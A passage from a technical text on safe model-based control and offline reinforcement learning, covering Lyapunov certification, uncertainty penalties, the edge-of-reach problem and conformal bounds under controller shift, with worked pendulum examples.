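The methods above need data from the whole domain before the controller runs. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a controller known to stabilize the plant in a small region, and collects data only where it can show that the plant will recover.

The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. The key assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of μ at all states and inputs and after every new measurement. This bound therefore covers all controllers at once, and it stays valid when the algorithm uses earlier data to decide where to measure next.

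To certify a region, the algorithm looks for the largest c such that a Lyapunov function V decreases in one step from every state with V ≤ c, even in the worst case that the model allows. Suppose V = 1.00 at some state and the model predicts 0.90 one step later, with an uncertainty of 0.06, so the worst case is 0.96. The algorithm checks only grid points, so it also needs a margin, say 0.03, to cover the states between them. The state passes because 0.96 is below 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. With twice the uncertainty, the worst case would be 1.02 and the state would fail, but it may pass later, once new measurements nearby reduce the uncertainty.

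The algorithm then repeatedly improves the controller, computes its certified region, and measures the plant. It considers only state-input pairs from which the plant is sure to stay in the region, and measures at the one where the model is most uncertain. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plant returns to its target from every state in every certified region, and no measurement takes it outside the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that, for an idealized version of the algorithm, the region eventually grows at least as large as one that could be certified if the dynamics were known up to a small error.

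To calculate the factor β, the engineer has to supply a limit on how irregular the model error can be. Like L, this limit is an assumption about states without data. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical β too conservative and set it to 2. If the error is normally distributed, it falls within two standard deviations with a probability of about 95% at any single state, but not at all states together. If the errors at 20 states were independent, all 20 would be within that range only 39% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly related, so the probability for a whole region is hard to determine.

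The experiment used a simulated pendulum with limited torque and an initial model whose mass was too low and which had no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true region from which the pendulum could recover. The pendulum never fell during learning. However, it has only two state variables, and the number of grid points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per dimension, four state variables require 100 million checks. The inputs don't add to this number because the controller fixes the input at each state.

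### Keep to well-sampled states over time

When neither a Lipschitz constant nor a Gaussian process is practical, an engineer can estimate how densely the training data cover each state-input pair and forbid pairs below some density. Checking this only a few steps ahead can lead the plant into a state where every input is forbidden. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot starts at 0 on a line of integers and earns reward for moving right. The data contain many moves in both directions. At the left end they also show the robot staying put, but at the right end they contain only a few examples of each of many actions.

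Suppose the ends are at −10 and 10, and the planner looks ten steps ahead. The first ten moves to the right are all well sampled, so the robot heads right. The data contain no moves back toward the start, so the robot continues to 10, where every available action is poorly sampled. On a long enough line, the same problem occurs for any fixed planning horizon, even if the planner knows the dynamics and data density exactly.

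A Lyapunov density model avoids this by assigning each pair the worst density that the plant must eventually pass through:

G(x₀,u₀) = min over future inputs of max over time of −log P(x_t,u_t).

P is the density of the training data, so a large −log P means sparse data. The maximum gives the value at the sparsest point along a future trajectory, and the minimum selects the inputs that make this point as well sampled as possible. If the controller accepts only pairs with G ≤ −log c, it will always have a next input that keeps the density at c or above. In the example, this rule sends the robot left. Kang and colleagues compute G by starting with −log P and repeatedly replacing the value at each pair with the larger of that pair's −log P and the lowest value reachable in the next step.

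The controller's remaining freedom depends on how the engineer collected the data. Kang and colleagues compare two datasets from an unstable linear plant. When the data come from random inputs centred on zero, the controller can use only a small part of the densely sampled region, because the inputs needed to stay there are rare in the data. When the data come from a noisy stabilizing controller, most of the densely sampled region is usable.

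The guarantee concerns data density and doesn't bound the residual. A model can be wrong even where it has plenty of data, as in the hand-solved example. A density limit would still have helped in that example. The data contained only the input −0.3, while the safety filter required at least 0.84, so no input would have met both conditions and the engineer would have noticed the conflict. Kang and colleagues have to assume that the model's error is small where the density is high to bound the gap between a plan's predicted and actual reward.

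The guarantee also weakens because G is learned from the data. Kang and colleagues' general error analysis discounts the future by a factor γ per step. After t steps, a density limit of c becomes c raised to the power γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 0.000003, before accounting for errors in learning G. For some systems, such as stable ones, the analysis also works without discounting.

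In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood glucose, planning with this constraint earned more reward than planning with a density constraint, a limit on the disagreement between several models, or no constraint. These comparisons used five training runs per task and the best threshold for each method, which the researchers found by testing many thresholds on the task itself. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, with an intermediate one it reached its target, and with a strict one it stood still, which kept it close to the data. An engineer with a real plant would have to find a good threshold without such trials, and methods that replace the hard limit with a penalty for leaving the data have the same difficulty.

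## Penalize uncertain predictions during optimization

A hard boundary forbids every state and input outside it, regardless of the risk or possible gain. Researchers in reinforcement learning more often let the optimizer go outside the data but penalize it for doing so. Most of their methods belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must find a good policy from fixed recordings without trying anything on the plant. The main techniques date from 2019 to 2022, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents uncertainty penalties as a common protection in this setting.

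### Ensembles

A penalty requires an estimate of the model's error at states and inputs without data. This estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The networks make nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful but tend to disagree elsewhere, because the data there don't determine the prediction. Each network often also predicts a standard deviation for the next state, which is meant to capture randomness in the plant.

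Both quantities are only proxies for the model's error. Networks with the same training data and design can make the same mistakes, and so agree on a wrong prediction.

### The penalized reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the estimated error from the reward at every step. With R(x,u) for the reward and q(x,u) for the error estimate, the policy is optimized in the learned model for

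R̃(x,u) = R(x,u) − λq(x,u),

where λ sets the price of uncertainty. Let J̃(π) be the score of policy π in the learned model with this reward. Under one condition, J̃(π) is a lower bound on the true score J(π).

To bound Ĵ(π) − J(π), consider a run that follows the model for the first j steps and the plant afterward. Its expected score is J(π) when j = 0 and approaches the model's prediction Ĵ(π) as j grows. Raising j by one replaces one plant step with a model step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is N, the score remaining after that step lies between 0 and N. The replacement therefore changes the expected score by at most N times the total variation distance between the plant's and the model's next-state distributions. Adding up these changes, with later steps discounted, gives the bound.

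If q(x,u) is at least this distance at every state and input, and λ = N − 1, then J̃(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. If q has the same value δ everywhere, the total penalty is δN(N − 1), which is the bound in the original simulation lemma. The advantage of a varying q is that the penalty can be small where the model is accurate.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for any policy π, the policy with the highest J̃ scores at least J(π) − 2λE(π) on the plant, where E(π) is the discounted total of q along π's runs in the model. E(π) should be small for the policy that recorded the data, so the new policy should perform at most slightly worse than that policy.

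Like the simulation lemma, this bound covers all policies at once, but it requires a limit on the model's error everywhere, including where there are no data. The theoretical penalty is also large. For N = 100, λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point cancels almost the whole reward of a step. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ and set q to the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble. They state that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

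### When the penalty works and when it fails

In the pendulum task with a choice of holding angles, the crude model replaces sin θ with θ − θ³/6, which wrongly makes two radians look better than one. A second model adds the next term of the series, θ⁵/120. Within half a radian of upright, the two models' predicted accelerations differ by less than 0.004 rad/s², so it is hard to tell them apart using recordings from that range. Let q be half the difference between their predicted torques, and let λ = 1.

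| Angle | Average predicted torque | q | Penalized torque | Torque on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 4.32 | 0.02 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| 2 radians | 4.13 | 0.69 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

Averaging the models isn't enough, because the average still favours two radians. The penalty reverses that choice, as it would with any λ above 0.29.

Suppose both models are cubic, with θ − 0.165θ³ in one and θ − 0.168θ³ in the other. At two radians they predict torques of 3.51 and 3.38, so q is only 0.06, while their average is wrong by 1.01. The penalized torque is 3.51 at two radians and 4.31 at one, and the optimizer again makes the wrong choice. A λ of about 16 would correct it, but the recordings give no basis for choosing such a value, and if the two models were identical, q would be zero and no λ would help.

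Such failures are more likely than the average quality of q suggests, because the optimizer maximizes the true score plus any overestimate that the penalty doesn't remove. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate policies look better than the best accurately scored candidate only because of model errors. If the penalty rules out 98 of them, the optimizer chooses one of the remaining two, so the engineer deploys a policy for which the estimate failed, even though it caught 98% of the harmful errors.

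### What the penalty achieved in experiments

In 2020, Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. In one task, the recordings showed a two-legged "half-cheetah" learning to run, and the new policy had to make it jump as well. In another, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run straight ahead and had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead. The table gives average returns over six training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. The last column uses the model's actual error as the penalty, which is available only in simulation.

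| Task | Predicted deviation as penalty | Disagreement as penalty | No penalty | Actual error as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, original task | 6406 ± 35 | 6449 ± 115 | 6409 ± 429 | 6984 ± 148 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4017 ± 144 | 3577 ± 461 | −981 ± 5625 | 3819 ± 136 |
| Ant, at an angle | 2531 ± 137 | 2256 ± 288 | 19 ± 49 | not available |

On the original task, the penalty made results more consistent but no better on average. It mattered when the policy had to do something the recordings didn't show. The best recorded run scored 1809 on the jumping task and 2312 on the angle task. Policies trained with either penalty beat the jumping score, but only those trained with the predicted-deviation penalty beat the angle score. When the ant had to turn further, the method almost matched the best recorded run at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

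Other results from the same paper fit the theory less well. On one dataset for a hopping robot, which mixed expert runs with weaker ones, imitating the recordings scored 111.9 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. A similar method without a penalty scored 56.0, and the penalized method scored only 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that the method often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert runs.

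### End the run where the models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-input pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between model and plant is guaranteed to be at most α. The method alters the model so that every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, where the policy receives a bad reward at every later step.

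If rewards lie between −1 and 1, HALT gives −1 and the distribution of initial states is known, the predicted score exceeds the true score by at most 2αN(N − 1). For N = 100 and α = 0.001, this bound is 19.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The loss from halting is small if the plant's best policy takes many steps to reach an unknown pair. If it takes T steps, the loss is at most 2N(1 − 1/N)^T. With N = 100, this bound is 1.3 for T = 500 but 181 for T = 10. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

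In practice, a state-action pair counted as unknown when any two of four networks disagreed by more than a tuned threshold. The guarantee therefore depends, like the reward penalty, on using disagreement as a substitute for model error. If the networks all make similar errors on a pair, it is treated as known.

They tested the method on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and it had the best average in 12 of the 20 cases. When they optimized in the plain model instead, performance on three of the robots could deteriorate after a few hundred updates, a sign of exploitation. In the altered model, performance improved steadily and the predicted score never substantially exceeded the real one. The quality of the data still limited the result. For the ant, the return was 3663 with recordings of a partly trained policy and 1001 with recordings of random movements.

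*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea with a different kind of network. It ends predicted runs where its model is unreliable and gives zero reward afterwards. Zero is pessimistic only if the run would otherwise have earned a positive reward. In the pendulum task, where torque is penalized at each step, an optimizer would select runs that end early. The reward after stopping therefore has to be low enough for the task.

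### Train against an adversarial model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid uncertainty estimates, which they consider unreliable for neural networks. Their policy maximizes its score in the worst model that still fits the data:

max over π of min over f̂ in M of Ĵ(π).

M contains the models whose predictions on the recordings are close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Away from the recordings, their predictions can be anything. If the plant is in M, the lowest score under any model in M can't exceed the true score.

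The algorithm approximates this by alternately updating the policy to raise the predicted score and changing the model to lower that score while still fitting the recordings. In the pendulum example with two cubic models, an adversary that could add a θ⁵ term could raise the predicted torque at two radians while hardly changing the fit near upright. An adversary restricted to cubics could reverse the choice only by changing the predicted acceleration at half a radian by about 0.04 rad/s², which precise data might rule out. So the method can expose an error that an ensemble misses, but only if the network can represent the correct alternative and training finds it. A limited number of training steps may not find the worst model.

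On 12 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings from simulated tasks, the method scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversary. On some datasets, however, the version without an adversary did best. On six datasets in which a simulated ant had to cross a maze, the method scored a total of 67, while the best method without a learned model scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive and run into walls.

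### Keep the predicted runs short

Model errors add up over fewer steps in a short prediction. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each predicted run at a recorded state, follow the current policy for a few steps and use the results as extra training data. If the dynamics stretch distances by 10% per step, predicting 5 steps instead of 50 makes the possible error about 190 times smaller. The safe-horizon theorem also supports using short horizons when a model is inaccurate.

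How short to keep the predicted runs is a matter of judgment. Janner and colleagues found their theoretical analysis too pessimistic because it implied that real data are always preferable to predicted data. They justified using the model by measuring how well it generalizes. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the predicted runs to where the model seems accurate.

A few steps don't show whether a policy succeeds in the end, so these methods also train a value function Q(x,u), which estimates the total future reward after applying input u in state x. Training repeatedly moves Q(x,u) towards

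R(x,u) + (1 − 1/N) Q(x′, π(x′)),

where x′ is the next state. The short run supplies R and x′, and Q itself supplies everything beyond. Errors in Q can therefore mislead the optimizer even if the model is perfect.

### The edge-of-reach problem

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data. This made both the model error and the penalty zero and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over six training runs. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include expert runs.

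| Robot and data | Learned model with penalty | Perfect model | Perfect model with cautious Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

For the hopper and the walker, removing all model error ruined the policy. Sims and colleagues trace the failure to states that a predicted run can reach only at its last step. For example, if all recordings start at 0 on a line, each step moves the plant by at most 1, and predicted runs last three steps, the plant can reach position 3 only at the end of a run. Training uses the value of position 3 to update the value of position 2, but never updates the value of position 3, because no predicted run continues from there.

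Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and the untrained network happens to assign position 3 a value of 50. With N = 100, position 2 then gets 49.5, position 1 gets 49.0 and the start gets 48.5. The policy moves toward position 3 for a reward that doesn't exist, and no data correct the error. In the benchmark, the estimated values grew without limit. The model's rewards stayed below 10, and exploiting them could have caused this growth only if they had been around 10⁸.

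In a small two-dimensional test with perfect dynamics, correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although these were only 0.4% of the states. For the benchmark, Sims and colleagues trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate, which gave the results in the last column of the table. Taking the lowest estimate penalizes disagreement about future reward rather than about the next state.

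The older penalties probably worked partly by accident. Far from the recordings, model uncertainty is higher and edge-of-reach states are more common, so a penalty on one also discourages the other. A good return therefore doesn't show that the penalty measures model error correctly, and improving the model may make the policy worse. Sims and colleagues caution that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. On a plant that is harder to model, model error and edge-of-reach states may occur together, and the engineer may need to guard against both.

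### Limited gains from a perfect model

More accurate dynamics also have diminishing returns in value expansion, a method that adds up the model's predicted rewards for several steps before relying on Q. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) compared learned and perfect models on five simulated tasks, with predictions of 1 to 30 steps and five training runs for each setting. With the perfect model, extending predictions to 5 or 10 steps usually made learning faster, but 20 or 30 steps added little, and 30 did slightly worse on two tasks. With learned models, predictions beyond 3 or 5 steps slowed learning on most tasks, and the half-cheetah agent didn't learn at all with 30.

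The perfect model didn't cause a collapse here, probably because these policies kept collecting new data from the simulator. Real runs continue past the last predicted step, so their data can correct the values there. An offline method collects no new data, so it can't make this correction.

### Repair the model with preferences

Penalties steer the policy away from model errors but leave the errors in place. *RENEW*, published in July 2026, tries to remove them without new runs on the plant. It relies on people's ability to notice easily when a predicted object passes through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the correct behaviour. A person compares two predicted transitions and says which is more realistic. Asking which is better for the task would favour errors like this one, since a robot that passes through walls reaches its goal sooner.

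The method trains the model to give realistic transitions a higher probability. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-probabilities the model assigns to two transitions, the modelled chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)). Training adjusts the model to make the recorded answers more likely. Since each answer provides little information, people mainly compare transitions from states where an ensemble of three networks disagrees.

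In simulated mazes, the researchers trained each network on 500 transitions and then used 1,600 comparisons to repair the model. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | Questions where networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
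| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing the questions also kept the model from losing accuracy it already had. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread questions increased the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted ones reduced it to 0.026. However, preferences are an inefficient substitute for data, since a model without initial training needed about a million comparisons to reach an accuracy similar to that from 1,000 recorded transitions.

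In these tests a program, rather than a person, answered the questions by comparing each prediction with the true transition, so the answers were more reliable than human ones would be. A person watching the pendulum, for example, would hardly notice that holding it at two radians takes a torque of 4.46 instead of 3.44. The researchers measured prediction errors and disagreement, but did not test whether a policy optimized in the repaired model does better on the plant. In the largest maze about 5% of the transitions were still wrong, and a policy can exploit even one false gap in a wall. The questions also share the penalty's weakness, because they rarely cover states where the networks agree on an error.

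### Why good returns are not a safety guarantee

Benchmark scores are averages, so a high score can hide rare failures. If a run scores 100 when a robot stays upright and 0 when it falls, an average of 95 means the robot falls in one run out of 20. Even a valid lower bound of 90 on the expected score would allow 10% of runs to end in a fall. The ± figures in the tables don't show how often a policy fails either, because they describe variation between trained policies, not between runs of the policy that an engineer would deploy.

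The penalty also lets high reward offset model error. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable when the goal is a high return, but a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty on a step where the barrier condition fails. Raising λ reduces this risk but does not bound it.

Researchers often tune these methods on the same system they use for the final test. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best. When they chose the setting from the training data alone, the total score on the 12 datasets fell from 826 to 786. That loss is modest in a simulator, but on a physical system, each poor setting tested could damage the robot.

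Finally, a policy's return does not measure the residual. A policy can score well because its task tolerates large model errors, or because a penalty happened to suppress faulty value estimates. Penalized search can produce a better candidate controller, but it does not provide the residual bound that the barrier condition requires.

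## Correct the bound for a change of controller

Statistical methods can sometimes convert a residual bound calibrated under an old controller into a valid bound for a new one, without any new runs. They need some information about how the two controllers' trajectory distributions differ, and the less the engineer knows about that difference, the larger the new bound has to be.

### Reweight the calibration runs

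It helps most to know how much more or less likely each recorded run would have been under the new controller. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this likelihood ratio as the run's weight:

w = p_new(run) / p_cal(run).

The engineer sorts the scores and appends +∞, as in the ordinary procedure, but now weights each score and gives +∞ the weight of the new run. The bound r is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total.

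To see why this works, suppose we mix the new run with the n calibration runs and hide which one is new. Each run is then the new one with probability proportional to its weight, so the new score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split procedure.

The engineer can compute the weights without knowing the plant. The probability of a run is the product of the probability of its initial state, the controller's probability of each input and the plant's probability of each next state. The initial states and the plant are the same under both controllers, so those factors cancel:

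w = ∏ π_new(u_t | x_t) / π_cal(u_t | x_t), multiplied over all steps t.

Here π(u | x) is the probability that a controller with some randomness in its choices applies input u in state x.

At 0.3 radians, the crude pendulum model has an error of 0.15 under a torque of 1 and 0.45 under a torque of 3. Suppose each run is a single decision. The calibration policy chooses the torque of 1 in 95% of runs, while the new controller chooses each torque half the time. Of 100 calibration runs, 95 have a score of 0.15 and 5 have a score of 0.45. For α = 0.1, the ordinary procedure uses the 91st smallest score, 0.15, as the bound, and the new controller's error exceeds this bound in half its runs.

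The weights are 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 for the small torque and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for the large one, so each group of runs has a total weight of 50. The new run hasn't happened yet, so the engineer treats its score as +∞ and gives it the larger weight, 10. The scores of 0.15 make up 45% of the total weight of 110, and all finite scores together make up 91%. The bound is therefore 0.45, which is correct for the new controller. With only 40 runs in the same proportions, the finite scores would make up 80% of the weight, and the bound would be infinite.

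The weights average about 1 over the calibration runs, so a finite bound requires roughly w_max(1−α)/α calibration runs, where w_max is the largest weight the new run could have. For 90% coverage (α = 0.1), that is about 9 × w_max runs.

The ratio must have the new controller's density in the numerator. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues has the calibration density there instead, which would give the invalid bound of 0.15 in the example.

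### When the calibration data shape the controller

These weights assume that the engineer fixed the new controller without looking at the calibration scores. If the scores determined the controller's margin, the problem is feedback covariate shift. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) adjust the weights for this dependence in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced the term. For each recorded run, they work out what the design procedure would have produced if that run had swapped places with the new one.

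To compute the weight of run i for a safety filter, the engineer would remove that run from the calibration set, insert a hypothetical score for the new run, recompute r and rebuild the filter. The weight is the probability of run i's inputs under the rebuilt filter, divided by their probability under the calibration policy. With 100 runs, this requires 101 filters for every hypothetical score. A small change in the data may change the resulting design abruptly, provided the order of the data doesn't matter. But the design procedure has to be automatic, because an engineer who tunes gains by hand can't say which gains they would have chosen with other data.

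An engineer may also record some runs, change the controller, record more runs and change it again. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, call this multistep feedback covariate shift. They prove that valid weights exist for data with any joint probability density, including this case. The weight of run i is the sum of the densities of all orderings of the n + 1 runs in which run i comes last, divided by the sum over all orderings. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density and every run gets the weight 1/(n+1).

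The theory therefore doesn't strictly need exchangeability, but exchangeability makes the computation easy. The general formula is impractical because it requires the joint density and a calculation over every ordering of the runs. Ten recorded runs and a new one have about 40 million orderings, and twenty and a new one have about 5 × 10¹⁹. Prinster and colleagues derive faster versions for cases where a learning program causes the shift, and report that these keep their coverage on simulated protein design and in active learning, where the program chooses which examples to learn from next.

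### Why the ratios often fail in control

The weight of a control run is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose the calibration policy pushes a cart left or right with equal probability, and the new controller pushes right 55% of the time. Each push right contributes a factor of 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, so a run of 100 such pushes has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the engineer assigns this weight, the largest possible, to +∞, a finite bound with 90% coverage requires about 124,000 calibration runs.

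That worst case is misleading for such a small change, because the new controller has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁶ of pushing right 100 times in a row. In more than 99% of its runs, the weight stays below 19. If the engineer uses 19 as the weight of +∞ and counts the remaining 1% of runs as failures, a few hundred calibration runs are enough. This doesn't work for larger changes. If the new controller pushes right 90% of the time, a typical run has 90 pushes to the right, and the calibration policy would produce that many in fewer than one in 10¹⁶ runs.

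Most feedback controllers are deterministic, so the ratios may not exist. Wherever two deterministic controllers differ, the new one always applies an input that the old one never applied. The recorded runs then get a weight of zero, and all the weight goes to +∞. In the hand-solved example, this happens at the first moment of every run.

Adding random noise to the inputs of both controllers makes the ratios finite, but the noise has to be large for the weighted runs to be useful. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the controllers' average inputs differ by σ/10 at each of 100 steps. By a standard formula for the effective sample size, 100 weighted runs are then equivalent to about 37 unweighted ones. With a difference of σ/2, they are equivalent to practically none. In the earlier pendulum calculation, the margin added a torque of about 1.07. If it did so at every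 step, keeping the difference to σ/10 would require a σ of about 10.7, but the torques considered there went only up to 7.

An engineer can avoid the product by having the calibration policy draw its gains at random at the start of each run and keep them until the run ends. The weight is then a single ratio of the probabilities of those gains. If the gains are normally distributed, the new controller's average gain can differ from the calibration policy's by one standard deviation for the same loss of information, however long the run is. The deployed controller must also draw its gains at random, and the calibration runs must have tried similar gains on the plant.

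### Enlarge the bound if only the size of the shift is known

If the ratios are unavailable, the engineer may still be able to limit how far apart the two distributions of scores are. Suppose their total variation distance is at most ε. The probability of any event then differs by at most ε between the controllers, so

P_new(s ≤ r) ≥ P_cal(s ≤ r) − ε ≥ 1 − α − ε.

The engineer restores coverage of 1 − α by calibrating at level 1 − α + ε. With 99 runs, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If ε reaches α, the required level is 100% and no finite bound is guaranteed. No method can avoid this without more information, because the change of controller could have moved a fraction ε of the runs to arbitrarily large scores.

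Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new controller's runs, are both f-divergences. Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction that works for any f-divergence. It computes the lowest coverage possible under any distribution within the allowed divergence, and raises the calibration level until that coverage is 1 − α. They note that a large shift can make the resulting bound infinite.

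The table compares how useful different kinds of knowledge are for the cart that the new controller pushes right 55% of the time. Both divergences are between the distributions of whole 100-step runs, and the corresponding divergences between the distributions of scores can't exceed them.

| What the engineer knows | Calibration runs for a finite bound with 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| The likelihood ratio of every run | A few hundred |
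| A Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.50 | About 4,000 |
| A total variation distance of at most 0.38 | No number is enough |

Total variation also does not measure how far the scores move. The survey cites recent methods that use Wasserstein distances, which do. If one can pair the runs of the two controllers so that the scores in each pair differ by at most 0.01, adding 0.01 to r is enough. This correction suits a plant whose residuals all grow slightly under the new controller.

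With any of these measures, the limit on the shift must hold for the controller that uses the enlarged bound. Enlarging r changes the controller again, and in the hand-solved example the residual still exceeds r after every correction. The engineer therefore needs an argument about the closed loop to justify ε, such as the sensitivity analysis that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use when they recalibrate.

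### Use a separate bound for each region

A single bound on the shift for all states and inputs is often too loose. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* uses a neural network to forecast a pedestrian's path from the current positions and the car's planned speeds. The method divides the network's possible inputs into regions and calibrates a separate bound on the forecast error in each.

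The main assumption is that within a region, the error distributions at two points differ in total variation by at most L_R times the distance between the points. If the region has diameter Δ, the error distributions under any two controllers then differ by at most L_R·Δ there. The bound is the 1 − γ + L_R·Δ quantile of the region's calibration errors, where γ is the allowed miscoverage. With γ = 0.15 and L_R·Δ = 0.05, this is the 90% quantile instead of the 85% quantile. With this γ, the theorem does not apply if L_R·Δ is 0.15 or more.

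The method also deals with part of the circular dependence. The planner looks up the bound for its current plan, improves the plan with that bound fixed, and looks up the bound again. If the new bound rules out the improved plan, the planner returns the previous one. The returned plan is therefore consistent with its own bound, which a safety filter with a single calibrated margin never checks.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how random the errors are. Suppose the forecast error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and its mean shifts by 0.1 m for every metre the car's position changes. L_R is then about 0.4 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.2 per metre, so with γ = 0.15 a region must be less than 0.75 m across. With a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the limit is 7.5 cm. If the errors are deterministic, any difference between them gives a total variation distance of 1, and no L_R works. The assumption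 therefore suits pedestrian forecast errors better than the deterministic residuals of a pendulum.

The paper acknowledges that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and suggests using a larger constant there. That helps if the change is steep but continuous. But if 30% of pedestrians switch at exactly the same distance from the car, two points on either side of that distance have error distributions up to 0.3 apart, however close the points are, so no finite constant is large enough.

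Regions are also wider than the speed ranges used to describe them in the results. In the region from 14 to 15 m/s, for instance, two plans can differ by 1 m/s at each of the nine planned speeds in the network's input, which puts them √9 = 3 units apart. With γ = 0.15, L_R would have to be below 0.05 per unit. The planner also uses the calibrated bounds to choose its plan, so it tends to favour regions whose bounds came out low by chance. The theorem doesn't account for this selection, though with 200,000 calibration samples the effect may be small.

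In simulated crossings, the collision rate was about 3.5% when the researchers ignored the shift by setting L_R = 0, and it fell to 0.3% as they raised L_R. A larger bound made the car more careful, but even 3.5% is far below the 15% failure probability that the method allows at each step. We therefore can't tell from the collision counts whether the correction restores the stated coverage or whether any particular L_R is right.

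Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou's method for predictive control outside the training data makes a similar assumption, but it measures the distance from each calibration point to the new state and input instead of dividing the space into regions. If the distribution can change by 0.1 per unit of distance, using calibration points half a unit away lowers coverage by 5 percentage points, and points more than one unit away can't support a claim of 90% coverage. The controller can therefore operate somewhat outside the data, up to a distance that depends entirely on the assumed rate of change.

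### Adjust the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal methods assume nothing about the shift. They raise the bound after a miss and lower it slowly otherwise. In the basic version that Lindemann and colleagues describe, the engineer starts with the target miss rate α and updates a working rate α_t after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the latest score exceeded its bound and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. The next bound is the quantile of past scores at the level 1 − α_{t+1}. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

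average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(ηT).

The working rate can't drift far below zero, because once it is negative the bound is infinite and the next step can't be a miss. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, and the average miss rate approaches α for any sequence of scores, even if the controller's decisions influence them.

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the miss rate is at most 10.1% over 10,000 steps and at most 21% over 100 steps. The first 12 steps can all be misses. A larger η reacts faster but makes the bound fluctuate more. A run with a miss rate of exactly 10% can still be unsafe, because the misses can all fall in the few moments when the car is closest to a pedestrian. The barrier argument needs the bound to hold at every moment of the run.

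An infinite bound also counts as a success under the guarantee. In the hand-solved example, the method would reach its target rate through steps where the bound is infinite, and at those steps no input satisfies the barrier condition. The formal guarantee would therefore hold even while the plant left the safe set.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* compared an adaptive method with region-wise bounds, using 200 simulated crossings per setting. The adaptive bounds didn't change during the first ten steps, because the method could adjust them only after comparing its forecasts with what happened. With one, five and nine pedestrians, the adaptive method succeeded in 97.0%, 92.5% and 93.5% of crossings, and the region-wise method in 99.5%, 99.5% and 100%. When the simulation included air resistance, both methods succeeded in every crossing,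 though the adaptive method drove more slowly and accelerated harder. The delay is therefore not always dangerous, but the long-run guarantee doesn't rule out cases where it is.

### Limit the new controller instead

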